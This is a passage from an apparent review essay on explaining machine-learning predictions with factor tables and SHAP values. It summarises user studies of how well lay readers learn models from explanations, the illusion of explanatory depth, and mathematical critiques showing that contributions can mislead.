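2. The participant saw the full table, including the explainer's total, and estimated the model's output again.
3. The participant saw the model's actual output and compared it with both estimates.

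At the end, participants typed in the factors they remembered for houses in general, for small houses and for large ones. They earned £9 for the session, which took a median of 96 minutes, plus three pence whenever an estimate they made without the table came within 10% of the model's output.

The results fall into different pairings depending on the task.

| Measure | Better groups | Other groups |
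|---|---|---|
| Time per house, factors hidden | Single, increments: 46.8 seconds | Separate, local: 55.7 seconds |
| Error on the explainer's total, factors hidden | Increments, separate: $134,200 | Single, local: $231,600 |
| Error on the model's output, factors hidden | Increments, separate, local: $172,600 | Single: $270,100 |
| Error on the model's output, table visible | Increments, separate, local: $66,000 | Single: $145,100 |

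Bo and colleagues describe these differences in estimates as 13% to 18% lower error, but those percentages are relative to the average house price of $589,800. Relative to the weaker group's error, the reductions are 42% for the explainer's total, 36% for the model's output with the factors hidden, and 55% with the table visible.

The last row is little evidence of learning, because the explainer's total was on the screen. If the faithfulness figures above also hold for the houses in the experiment, a participant who copied the total would have been off by about $81,000 with the single table and by about $54,000 on average across the other three. The better groups did slightly worse than copying would have. The group with the single table did much worse, perhaps because people could see that the table's totals were often wrong and tried to correct them.

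The rows with hidden factors test what people learned, but the test was made easier by software that did the arithmetic once participants typed in the factors they remembered. Participants also saw the model's actual output after every house, and could have learned from those prices without thinking about factors. Nobody took the test without an explanation, so the experiment compares one kind of table with another and can't show how much the tables added to this feedback.

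Participants with increments did no better on any measure of estimation than those with two separate tables, but they were about nine seconds quicker per house, and as quick as those with the single table. That is a reasonable result for a design meant to be both short and faithful, but it is narrower than the claim that increments improve understanding.

The local tables did better than the argument predicts. Bo and colleagues expected people who had studied local factors to do worst once the tables were gone, since those factors apply only to houses like the one explained. They write in their summary that understanding from local tables did not last. Yet across all houses, participants trained on local tables estimated the model's output with the factors hidden about as well as those with increments or separate tables. They fell behind only on large houses. There, the groups with increments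 or separate tables had errors $104,600 smaller than the $292,800 average of the single and local groups. (The paper also prints $104,600 as the average error of the better groups, which must be a slip.)

Participants' recall of the factors supports the view less. For most factors, recall did not differ significantly between the tables. The exception was the adjustment, which participants with increments recalled more accurately, by about $456,000, than those with single or local tables. That difference is large relative to the adjustment, which ranges from about −$700,000 to −$1.7 million. But the adjustment is the only number in the table that isn't a rate, so remembering it doesn't help anyone work out what a bathroom or a better grade is worth. Recall with increments was not significantly better than with separate tables.

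Participants rated all four tables about equally, although Bo and colleagues had expected the increments to get the best ratings. On a scale from −3 to +3, helpfulness averaged 0.84, and the ease of estimating without an explanation averaged −0.75.

All four tables had a factor column, so no group saw contributions alone. The experiment therefore tests which factors people learn best, but not whether factors carry over better than contributions. That claim rests only on the arithmetic.

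Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their test was small, with four attributes, one split and one topic that most people understand, and that participants had little time to learn. They suggest that a longer course could start with a few attributes and add more, or constrain factors to round numbers that are easier to remember. They think longer practice might also help people using separate tables, though perhaps less than it would help people using increments. They consider the method suited to beginners and don't expect it to help experts much.

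### Carrying factors to another prediction

Bo and colleagues transfer factors from one house to another. Wang and colleagues ask whether people can transfer them from one model to another, for instance from a model that predicts diabetes to one that predicts heart disease.

People try to learn a model from its factors without being encouraged to. Wang and colleagues watched 16 students, some of whom had factors for one prediction task and no explanation for the other. One of these students used the factors from the first task to do "mental math" for the task without an explanation. In a later session with a different set of attributes, another student copied factors across according to their position in the table. Both students had learned something they could reuse, as the group argues they should, but they used it where it didn't apply.

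The remedy is to show how the factors change. Wang and colleagues write every such change in one form:

w_new = A × w_old + b

Here w_old is the list of factors the reader already knows, and w_new is the list for the new situation. A is a grid of multipliers and b is a list of amounts to add. Different choices of A and b give three kinds of change, which Wang and colleagues call translation, scaling and mapping.

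*Shifting* adds the increments in b to the old factors, which A leaves unchanged. This is the same method as Incremental XAI. For example, if b adds $120,000 to the factor for living area, the factor goes from $95,000 to $215,000.

*Scaling* multiplies each factor by its own number and adds nothing. In the table for scaling from diabetes to heart disease, age counts 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes, and body mass index (BMI) counts about the same for both. Average blood sugar counts 5.1 times less for heart disease and in the opposite direction.

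*Mapping* is used when the attributes change. A doctor may think in terms of BMI, which is weight divided by the square of height, while a patient may prefer weight and height. For people of about average weight and height, BMI is roughly a multiple of weight minus a multiple of height, plus a constant. For someone who weighs 80 kilograms and is 1.70 meters tall, one more kilogram adds about 0.35 to BMI, and one more centimeter subtracts about 0.33. If, for illustration, each BMI point added 2 percentage points to a predicted risk, a kilogram would have a factor of about +0.7 and a centimeter a factor of about −0.65.

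The general rule follows from one requirement, which is that both descriptions of the same person have to give the same prediction. Measure all values from the average, so that the constant is the same on both sides and cancels. If the old values can be calculated from the new ones as

x_old = M × x_new

then the sum of old factors times old values equals the sum of new factors times new values only if

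w_new = Mᵀ × w_old

where Mᵀ is the grid M with its rows and columns swapped. Values therefore travel from the new attributes to the old, and factors travel back through the same multipliers. The group's air pollution table has a simple case. One degree of extra temperature goes with about 0.7 units less air pressure, and each unit of pressure has a factor of −1.8 for the concentration of fine particles. The factor for temperature is −0.7 × −1.8, or about 1.3.

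The changes can also be chained, but their order affects the result. Suppose large houses add $120,000 to a living-area factor of $95,000, and a second model multiplies the factor by 1.1. Shifting first gives ($95,000 + $120,000) × 1.1 = $236,500. Scaling first gives $95,000 × 1.1 + $120,000 = $224,500. Wang and colleagues expect readers to find such chains difficult and did not test them.

As before, the software keeps the number of changes small. It fits the old and new factors together and penalizes every increment that differs from 0 and every scale that differs from 1. For mapping, the penalty discourages changing the attributes that both sets share and linking attributes that are barely related. Linking two tables in this way barely reduced faithfulness. The linked explainers reproduced about 72% of the variation in the model's predictions for diabetes, 74% for heart disease and 88%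 for air pollution, within one percentage point of explainers fitted separately.

A scale of 0.2 looks closer to 1 than a scale of 5 does, although one divides by five and the other multiplies by five. Wang and colleagues therefore print these scales as "5× Smaller" and "5× Bigger". Mapping was harder to show. They first tried putting the grid inside the table, but pilot users found it overwhelming. They then tried a diagram of crossing lines, which was messy. They settled on a separate diamond-shaped grid that highlights the relevant row when the reader hovers over a cell.

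### Whether the transferred factors helped

The first of two experiments tested scaling, with 400 participants who had passed the screening. Some worked on diabetes and heart disease, and the rest on two sizes of particle in Beijing's air. Everyone saw factor tables for either one of their two tasks. For the second task, each participant got no table, the first task's table, an ordinary table for that second task, or a table showing the first task's factors with the scales beside them. They then estimated outputs for 20 cases from both tasks, in the same three steps as in the house experiment.

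Wang and colleagues scored these estimates against the explainer's total rather than the model's output, so their "decision faithfulness" measures how well people learned the table. In the health application, someone with a perfect score would still be wrong about the model fairly often, because the explainer leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained.

A second score measured whether people mixed up the two tasks. It compares how far a participant's estimate is from the right explainer's answer with how far it is from the other explainer's answer. Suppose the heart disease table gives a patient a 60% risk and the diabetes table gives 30%. A participant who answers 50% for heart disease is 10 points from the heart disease table's answer and 20 from the diabetes table's, so the score is positive.

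On both measures, people with the scaled tables did best on the second task. The evidence is clearer for air pollution than for health. The study made 70 statistical comparisons, so Wang and colleagues corrected for chance findings by accepting an effect only if its p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference by chance, was .0205 or lower. By that standard, the kind of table had no significant overall effect on the accuracy of estimates in the health application, but its effect did depend on which of the two tasks the case belonged to.

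The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about memory. Wang and colleagues write that people with scaled tables recalled factors better than every other group. But in their summary of findings for the second task, people with scaled tables and people with ordinary tables did equally well, and only people who had seen no table did worse. The more cautious reading is that a table helps people remember the second task's factors, and that scales have no demonstrated advantage over printing the factors without them.

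People with scaled tables were better than people with two ordinary tables at judging how much larger or smaller a factor was in the second task. This is the clearest result in favor of the method, but the test gave scaled tables an advantage because they print that ratio, while people with ordinary tables had to work it out. Both groups did equally well when the question was only whether a factor pointed the same way in both tasks.

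The ratings again showed few differences. In the air pollution application, people found any table for the second task more helpful than none, and they found the relationship between the tasks clearer with the scaled table. Neither difference appeared in the health application, and perceived ease of use did not differ significantly between the tables in either application. Several of the 16 students had also preferred ordinary tables because they were easier to understand.

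The second experiment tested mapping with 222 participants and the diamond-shaped grid. Weight and height replaced high blood pressure and BMI in the health application, and temperature replaced pressure in the air pollution application. Participants saw no table, an ordinary table or a mapped table for the new set of attributes.

For air pollution, people made the best estimates and remembered the new factors best with the mapped table. For health, they did no better on either measure with it than with an ordinary table. The kind of table had no significant overall effect on whether people mixed up the two sets of attributes, and it made no difference to memory for the original factors or to any of the ratings.

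Wang and colleagues also report that people with the grid better understood which attributes go together. The p-value was .0106 in the air pollution application, just below this experiment's stricter significance threshold of .0114, but .0148 in the health application, which is above the threshold.

Interviews suggest why the grid did poorly. Six of the eleven students who tried it found the relationships clear, and some liked not having to relearn the shared attributes. But a public administration student and a nursing student did not understand it, and another complained that it had too many numbers. Students with ordinary tables sometimes guessed that two attributes were related because their factors were similar, but that similarity can be a coincidence.

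Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling is easier to learn than mapping, and they suspect that shifting is easier still, because adding is simpler than multiplying. They haven't compared the three directly. They also expect the method to fail when two subjects have little in common, such as house prices and health, and to carry any mistake in the original factors over to the new ones.

Wang and colleagues think such tables suit only some lay users, those who are comfortable with numbers and willing to concentrate. The bonus payments in the experiments encouraged participants to concentrate more than they might in ordinary use. For everyone else, they suggest a simpler display that shows only the factors above some threshold and requires no multiplication. They also sketch a table with an extra row, a "faithfulness correction", which makes the contributions add up to the model's output.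 Readers would then not have to reconcile two different totals, but the correction is specific to each case, so they could not apply it to the next one.

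## The view that the tables make people feel they understand

In the factor-table experiments, people rated the tables about equally, even when some led to much better estimates than others. Some researchers also worry about ratings because, they argue, a short list of signed numbers for one case leaves readers believing they know how the model works in general. Many studies never check this belief, because they ask people whether they understand and accept the answer.

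The list is short because the method has reduced a complicated model to a few amounts, and those amounts may not hold for the next case. Take an invented model that gives self-employed applicants in rural areas a 60% risk of defaulting on a loan, and everyone else 20%. If half of all applicants are self-employed, half live in rural areas, and the two are unrelated, the average risk is 30%. For a self-employed rural applicant, SHAP divides the 30 points above the average equally between the two factors, so the list shows "self-employed: +15". For a self-employed applicant in a city, the same entry is +5, even though the model would also give that person 20% if they had a salaried job. Both lists are correct for their own case, but a reader who sees only the first will naturally conclude that self-employment adds 15 points in general, and won't discover the mistake without having to predict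 the model's output for another applicant.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, connect this belief with the *illusion of explanatory depth*, a form of overconfidence that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named in 2002. They found that laypeople rated their own knowledge lower once they had to explain how something works or apply what they knew. Researchers first showed the effect for devices such as crossbows and bicycles and for natural phenomena such as tides, and later studies found it for voting and mental disorders. It is weaker for facts, for procedures such as baking, and for the plots of films. It affects almost everyone, unlike the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate their performance.

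Chromik and colleagues list four suspected causes. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They also mistake being able to name the parts of a system for knowing how the parts work together. They have trouble telling what a complete explanation would contain, though they can easily tell when they have named a capital city. Most people rarely have to explain anything complicated, so they get little practice.

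The researchers expected the first two causes to matter most for SHAP values. Readers may condense several cases into a rule and later remember the rule but not the cases that contradict it. Once they know which attributes a model uses and have seen some of their effects, they may also feel they know how it reaches all its predictions.

### Sixteen loan requests

To test this, Chromik and colleagues asked people to imagine being private lenders on a lending website. A spreadsheet called SHAPTable, similar to the one in *Making SHAP Rap*, listed 16 loan requests with the predicted risk of default for each. The model was a random forest that used seven attributes and correctly predicted 83% of the cases held back for checking. The shading again showed each attribute's SHAP value, here measured from a starting risk of 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted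 risk by 7 percentage points. Effects of less than one point had no color. Participants could call up 16 new requests or invent an applicant and see the prediction.

Forty people from a university mailing list took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online on their own. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. Level 1 meant being able to name attributes the model uses, level 4 meant understanding their relative importance, and level 7 meant understanding the effect of each value and the possible interactions. The average ratings were as follows.

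| Stage just completed | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the predictions without explanations | (skipped) | 4.33 |
| Exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing 50 to 100 words on how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the online group, half the participants raised their rating by at least one level after seeing the shading. The average rating then barely changed until they got the results, when 67% lowered theirs. In the moderated group, 48% lowered their rating after the writing task and 45% did so after the results. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated themselves lower than they had after exploring the table.

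The test had eight questions. Six asked for the model's prediction to within a band of 20 percentage points, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Someone guessing would get about 1.9 right. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. Their wrong answers were also closer to the correct ones than guesses would be, so they had learned a little.

The moderated group spent 9.8 minutes exploring the table, while the online group spent 3.8, and the moderated group also spent longer on the writing. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining a model to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people willing to make the effort. That is plausible, but the two groups also came from different places, and only the moderated group had someone to answer questions.

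Six participants thought aloud in moderated sessions, and their comments give some idea of how they built general rules from single cases. They scanned the colors for patterns, and one looked for "global heuristics that always apply". Another soon decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then looked at more requests and found an exception. Exceptions like this guided most of the participants' reasoning. They copied an odd case into the simulator, changed one value at a time, and compared pairs of applicants.

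All six realized that attributes interact, but they often misjudged how much. When an effect surprised them, they tended to remember only part of it, such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", and overlook that another attribute, such as gender, also played a part. Some assumed that an effect must always go in one direction, so that two dependents would count for more than one, and called the model illogical when it didn't. Several found it hard to tell when an exception should change the rule.

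### Illusion or ordinary recalibration

People who learn that they got fewer than three answers out of eight right have good reason to lower their rating, so the fall could reflect sensible learning from a test rather than an earlier illusion. But if people's first ratings had been right on average, pleasant and unpleasant surprises would have roughly canceled out. The online average instead fell by a full point, which suggests that most people had expected to do better.

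But the rating and the test measure slightly different things. Someone who rates their understanding as 4 is claiming only to understand which attributes matter more than others. They could understand that and still be unable to place an applicant between 41% and 60%. Some of the fall may therefore come from people learning what the researchers meant by understanding and then using the scale more strictly.

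It is also unclear how much of the overconfidence came from the table. The online participants rated themselves at 4.33 after seeing predictions with no explanation. Their ratings rose by 0.42 with the shading, then fell by 0.99 after the results, ending well below where they had started. Most of the confidence they lost after the test seems to have been there before they saw any SHAP values. This fits the original theory that people have vague ideas about how many things work, including things nobody has explained to them.

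The study had no control group, since everyone went through the same stages. The most useful control group would spend the same time with the same requests and predictions, but without the shading, then take the same test and see their results. If the shading creates an illusion of understanding, people who saw it should rate their understanding higher than the control group does, by more than their scores justify, and their ratings should fall further after they see their results. If both groups' ratings fell equally, the drop would reflect a general overconfidence about models.

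A second comparison could use a truly linear model with a complete factor table. A rule drawn from one case would then hold for the others, so if ratings still fell after the test, false generalization could not be the reason.

### An admissions model with a control group

An earlier experiment did have a control group, and its results go against the view that explanations raise confidence more than knowledge. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested explanations of a linear model that sorted graduate school applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. The control group saw only a list of the 15 attributes the model used.

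The other participants saw applicants' profiles and the model's decisions in one of four displays. Two of the displays also showed the model's workings in a chart of linear contributions, a bar whose colored segments for the weighted attributes added up to the decision. In one display with the bar and one without, people could change an applicant's values and see the resulting decision. In the other two, they could only browse.

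The test had 12 questions. In some, Cheng and colleagues replaced an attribute's name with a label such as "Unnamed Attribute 1" and asked what would happen if its value rose. People couldn't use common sense to answer these questions. When the name is shown, almost anyone would guess that better grades help an applicant, so a right answer about grades is little evidence of what a person has learned from the display.

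These averages, calculated from the study's regression coefficients, cover the 199 people whose answers the researchers kept.

| Display | Right answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.70 |
| Browsing, no workings | 5.2 | 4.98 |
| Browsing, with workings | 6.0 | 5.00 |
| Changing values, no workings | 6.9 | 5.34 |
| Changing values, with workings | 7.5 | 5.39 |

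Being able to change values raised both people's scores and their ratings of their own understanding. Showing the workings raised scores but hardly changed those ratings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people underestimated their understanding because the bar showed how complex the model was, or that the extra mental work reduced their confidence.

The gain from showing the workings is smaller than the paper's main figure of 1.09 more right answers, which appears, from the coefficients, to count the control group among the people who browsed without workings. Among people who browsed, those with the bar got about 0.8 more answers right than those without it. Among people who could change values, the difference was about 0.6. The clearest result is that people who browsed with the bar got 1.3 more answers right than the control group, while their ratings were only 0.3 higher, a difference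 that could be due to chance.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because people who generalize from one applicant are usually right about a linear model and often wrong about a random forest. SHAPTable also had half as many attributes and left small effects uncolored, which may have made its model look simpler than it was. Both studies suggest that people can feel they understand a model when they know little about it. Cheng and colleagues' control group saw only a list of attributes and still rated its understanding above the middle of the scale.

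People who were more familiar with technology rated their understanding higher but scored no better, so a high rating may partly reflect how comfortable people feel with technology. People with a bachelor's degree got about one more answer right but didn't rate their understanding higher.

### What readers infer from missing information

Later work by Xuan, Small and colleagues, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked more closely at where readers go wrong by separating what an explanation states from what it leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the UK, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, and showed them explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. Half the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models are simple enough to explain exactly, so an unfaithful explainer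 could not have caused any misunderstanding.

Every participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. One statement was about something in the explanation and the other was about something it left out, so the correct answer to the second was "impossible to infer".

| Explanation | Right about what it stated | Example of what it left out |
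|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of importance scores for the whole model | 68% | Whether a higher value raises the risk |
| Map of the predictions as two attributes vary | 85% | Whether those two attributes matter most |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% | Whether the attributes in it matter most |
| The model itself, as an equation or a tree | 50% | The combined effect of two attributes |

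When asked about matters the explanation left out, people did best with the smallest-change explanation, but even then only 39% recognized that they couldn't tell. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for about two of the eight statements, although it was right for four. Some may have avoided it because quiz questions normally have a definite answer, which would make the misunderstanding look worse than it was.

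People who drew an unsupported conclusion from the importance chart were more confident than those who realized they couldn't tell from it. The same was true of people shown the model itself. With the other two explanations, the difference could have been due to chance. When the information people were asked about was present, those with right answers were more confident than those with wrong ones.

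Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations are more misleading when they are easier to understand. Their data support this only in part. The smallest-change explanation was hard to read and led to fewer unsupported conclusions. But the model itself was just as hard to read, and people did only somewhat better on what it left out than with the importance chart, a difference that could be due to chance. Individuals who were good at reading the explanations also did not draw more unsupported conclusions than others.

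The importance chart left out the direction of each effect, which a factor table includes. But the people who saw the logistic regression itself had its factors, in an equation with a table of coefficients, and participants rated this version the hardest of the four to understand. It gave the formula for turning a sum into a probability but did not work through the arithmetic row by row, so that rating is a poor guide to how people would manage with the tables in the previous section.

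### Telling readers what an explanation leaves out

If readers guess at what an explanation leaves out, one remedy is to give them the missing information. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes combining explanations so that each supplies what another lacks, and names the illusion of explanatory depth as the main bias to overcome. The interviews in *Explanation Navigator* suggest that putting explanations side by side isn't enough. Nine people with no training in machine learning saw three explanations of a credit decision, first separately and then together. They tended to settle on one they liked and use it for every question. When another explanation seemed to agree with their misreading, they took it as confirmation.

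The same researchers then ran an online experiment, in which 158 of the 316 participants saw charts of SHAP values. One group had only the chart and a short note about it. A second group could also question a chatbot that pointed out when the chart couldn't answer their question. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied an explanation that could answer it. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. Every question included the option "Cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of the ten.

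| | Chart only | Chatbot states limits | Chatbot also supplies another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about what the chart stated | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Recognized what it left out | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

People's scores on what the chart stated rose with the chatbots. Those scores should have fallen if the chatbots had simply made people readier to answer "cannot tell". Part of the gain may come from extra practice, because the groups with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study and had to ask at least five questions about each practice applicant.

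Despite these differences, the three groups did not differ significantly in how easy they rated the chart to understand. The group whose chatbot only stated limits rated the chart as less detailed than the chart-only group did. Both groups saw the same chart, but the group that rated it lower had a better idea of what was missing from it.

### What a rating of understanding measures

Besides being inflated by the illusion, ratings of understanding can miss real differences in knowledge. Baer and colleagues ran an experiment with highlighted line graphs, comparing four groups whose highlights covered between 55% and 100% of the right place. With fully correct highlights, people correctly predicted 69% of the simulated AI's decisions, and 59% of them agreed that they understood how it worked. With the two least accurate kinds of highlight, people correctly predicted 54% and 53% of the decisions,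 barely better than chance, but 40% and 37% of them said they understood.

The ratings fell as the explanations got worse, but they would be a poor way to find out which people had understood. The five ratings correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.83, but each correlated with accuracy at 0.24 at most, averaged over the four groups. People seem to have formed a general impression of the explanation and used it to answer all five questions. In the group with fully correct highlights, the correlations with accuracy reached 0.43. Even there, the ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy among people who predicted fewer than 80% of the decisions, and these people would have had the most to gain from knowing that they hadn't understood. Since the highlights marked stretches of a graph, these results may not apply to tables.

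Researchers still use such ratings as evidence for further claims. *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, from November 2026, reports that people who felt they understood a chart better also trusted the AI more, and that the rise in perceived understanding statistically accounts for part of the rise in trust. It cautions that this does not establish a causal mechanism, because the experiment measured perceived understanding but did not manipulate it separately. Even a causal link would show only that feeling informed makes people trust an AI more, whether or not they have understood it.

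## The view that the numbers do not mean what readers take them to mean

A reader can check every row, get the arithmetic right, and still form false beliefs about the model. Several critics, most of whom work on the mathematics of explanations, say the problem lies in what a contribution measures. People tend to read +$40,000 for living area as meaning that the estimate would be $40,000 lower without it, or that more living area would raise the estimate. They also tend to read a contribution of zero as meaning that the attribute makes no difference. For many models these readings are false, even when the software computes the contributions correctly.

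Two of these readings can be wrong even for a linear formula. In the example of the invented houses, living area can have a negative or zero contribution, measured from the average, even though a larger area would raise the estimate. A factor column prevents both mistakes. But if the model isn't linear, there may be no single factor that would make the readings true.

### When attributes multiply

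Suppose a model multiplies two attributes, a and b. Both are 1 in the case being explained, and an unknown attribute counts as 0. The output is 1, and the baseline, with neither attribute known, is 0.

Suppose a model outputs a × b, and both attributes are 1 in the case being explained and 0 in the baseline. If a becomes known first, the output stays at 0, because 1 × 0 = 0. The output then rises to 1 when b becomes known, so b gets all the credit. In the opposite order, a gets all the credit. SHAP averages over the two orders and gives each attribute 0.5. But removing either attribute when both are present lowers the output by 1, twice the contribution SHAP gives it.

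Dividing the credit differently would not fix this. The losses from removing each attribute on its own add up to 2, but contributions that add up to the output can total only 1, so they can't also show those losses.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) names the competing numbers. An attribute's "pure" effect is what it adds when nothing else is known, which is 0 here. Its "full" effect is what it adds when everything else is known, which is 1 here. The Shapley value is a "partial" effect and lies between the two. All three correctly describe the same model and the same case.

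*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) proves that when a model multiplies independent attributes that each average zero, SHAP gives them equal shares whatever their values. For example, if a model multiplies a and b, and a is 10 and b is 0.1, the output is 1 and each attribute gets 0.5. But adding 1 to a would raise the output by only 0.1, while adding 1 to b would raise it by 10.

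A local factor table does better here, and its factors are right as long as only one attribute changes. The best linear approximation near a = b = 1 is a + b − 1, so the table has two factors of 1 and an adjustment of −1. It correctly predicts an output of 0 if just one attribute drops to 0. But if both drop to 0, it predicts −1 when the model's output is 0, and if both rise to 2, it predicts 3 when the output is 4.

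Contributions can mislead even when there is only one attribute. Kumar and colleagues use the example of a model 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the SHAP value of x is +2. Because 2 is the maximum output, raising x would lower the output, to 1 at x = 2, although the positive SHAP value might lead this person to hope for an increase.

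### A negative factor for better construction

The local factor table that Bo and colleagues produced with LIME for the 66-year-old house has a similar problem. Its factor for construction quality is −$7,100 per grade. Taken literally, this means that raising the house from grade 6 to grade 10 would lower its price by $28,400. In their caption, Bo and colleagues interpret the factor to mean that each increase in grade lowers the price of similar houses by $7,100, though this may not hold for very different houses. The explainer's total is within 0.1% of the model's output, so the gap printed under it gives readers no reason for doubt.

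But the gap tests only the total, and the four factors and the adjustment could all vary without changing it. If we change the factor for grade to +$7,100, its contribution goes from about −$43,000 to about +$43,000. Lowering the adjustment from $396,000 to about $311,000 then restores the original total. Four factors of zero and an adjustment of $336,000 would match the model's output equally well. In the printed table, the adjustment is larger than the total, and the four attributes together subtract only about $62,000.

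LIME fits the factors to the model's outputs for many variants of the house, so the factors contain some information about how the model behaves nearby. The printed gap doesn't show how good that fit was. The model is also a random forest. Its output changes in steps, so it may barely change around this house. In that case, the true effect of grade could be close to zero and the minus sign could mean very little.

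The same paper's base factors, which cover all houses under 2,500 square feet, put grade at +$140,000. Their total for this house is $296,000, which is $40,000 below the model's output. The table with the less accurate total therefore has the more believable grade factor. That factor may still be unfaithful to the model, which may have learned something strange about old houses. Running the model on the same house with a grade of 7 would show how much the change in grade affects its prediction.

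Showing the gap is still worthwhile, because readers can use it to see when the total is wrong. To test the factors as well, a designer would have to raise each attribute in turn, rerun the model and the explainer, and print those gaps too.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Examples like these leave open whether a clever reader could still extract something reliable from contributions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for an important group of methods there is no general way to do it. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

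- The method is *complete*: the contributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of reference cases.
- The method is *linear*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of one attribute each, every attribute gets the contribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference case to the case being explained. LIME is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

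The theorem is about a reader who wants to choose between two descriptions of the model near one case, for instance that its output rises with living area or that it falls. The reader has only the contribution to go on. Bilodeau and colleagues judge any rule for choosing by its worst results, which are the success rates it can guarantee for every rising model and for every falling model. They prove that these two rates can't add up to more than 100%, or in statistical terms:

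specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin reaches that limit with 50% and 50%. Always answering "rising" reaches it with 100% and 0%.

The proof requires that the attribute can vary around the case and that some of the reference cases lie outside the range the reader is asking about. It also requires that the models under consideration are flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and vary freely outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't.

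A small example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose two models use only living area, and both predict a price of $340,000 for a 1,500-square-foot house. Slightly above that size, one model's predictions rise and the other's fall. Each model's predictions for much smaller and much larger houses can be chosen so that its average is $300,000. Completeness then requires living area to have a contribution of +$40,000 in both models, so a reader can't use the contribution to tell them apart. The same problem remains with more attributes, because both models may ignore them.

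This claim is about the worst case. Any rule a reader adopts will fail on some models, but contributions may still be informative about a typical model. For one simple family of curved models, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the sign of the contribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and a half of the time, which is better than chance but not by enough to rely on.

They also tested the methods on real data, including five tables on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and took 20 cases. They found the right answers by running each network on copies of a case with one attribute raised or lowered by up to 10% of its range. In almost all the tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing, both on whether to raise or lower an attribute and on whether the output was sensitive to it.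 On the tables, LIME and the model's own slope sometimes did much better, but in many tests they were no better than guessing.

That difference favors factors over contributions for questions about small changes. LIME ran here on values close to the case and without ranges, so its coefficients were true local factors. People also use SHAP for such questions, though a defender could reply that it was never meant to answer them, since it divides up a prediction's distance from the average. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the values, though it may still be true.

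Their own remedy is to put the question to the model directly by changing the attribute and running the model again. Suppose the output can't change by more than 1% for each 1% change in an attribute, and we want to know whether a change of up to 5% could move it by at least 1%. Their formula for the chance of detecting such an effect with n random trials of a single attribute is

1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

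which passes 90% at five trials. If ten attributes can change together, the number rises to roughly 20,000. Direct testing is therefore cheap for the questions lay readers are most likely to ask, such as what another bathroom would do to the price. Each answer covers only the change that was tried, however, and gives the reader no rule to take to the next house.

### Whether Shapley's rule suits explanations

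Kumar and colleagues object to Shapley's rule for sharing credit itself. It is the only rule with all four of the properties listed in the first section, and its supporters treat this as a strong argument for it. One of those properties requires that when a model is the sum of smaller models, each attribute's share is the sum of its shares in the smaller models. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls this requirement "mathematically convenient". Without it, a rule could give equal credit to every attribute that ever affects the output, which would tell readers nothing useful about a linear model. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative about a model that multiplies its attributes together, if the reader wants to know which change would move the output most.

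The shares also depend on which columns are in the data. Suppose the table for our house lists living area twice, in square feet and in square meters. The second column adds no information. If the calculation accounts for correlations between attributes, the extra column changes the SHAP values from the first section as follows.

| Attribute | Without the duplicate | With the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
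| Bathrooms | −$8,750 | −$8,333 |
| Living area, square feet | −$33,750 | −$17,083 |
| Living area, square meters | | −$17,083 |
| Total | −$42,500 | −$42,500 |

The predictions haven't changed, but the figure in each living-area row is now about half what it was. The figure for bathrooms changes too, because bathrooms now come first in a third of the possible orders instead of half. Kumar and colleagues point out that in a fairness audit, a sensitive attribute can look less influential because the data contain a harmless-looking copy of it.

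The alternative is to fill in unknown attributes as if they were independent, as Kernel SHAP does. A column the model never uses then gets a contribution of zero. But the software has to run the model on impossible houses, such as one whose area is listed as both 1,500 square feet and 300 square meters. The training data contained no such houses, so the model's predictions for them are arbitrary, but they still affect the contributions.

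This reliance on artificial cases also makes deception possible. Slack and others showed in 2020, as Kumar and colleagues describe, that a model can discriminate on a protected attribute while its explanations make it look fair. A contribution of zero for that attribute is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it, especially if the company reporting the number has a reason to hide discrimination.

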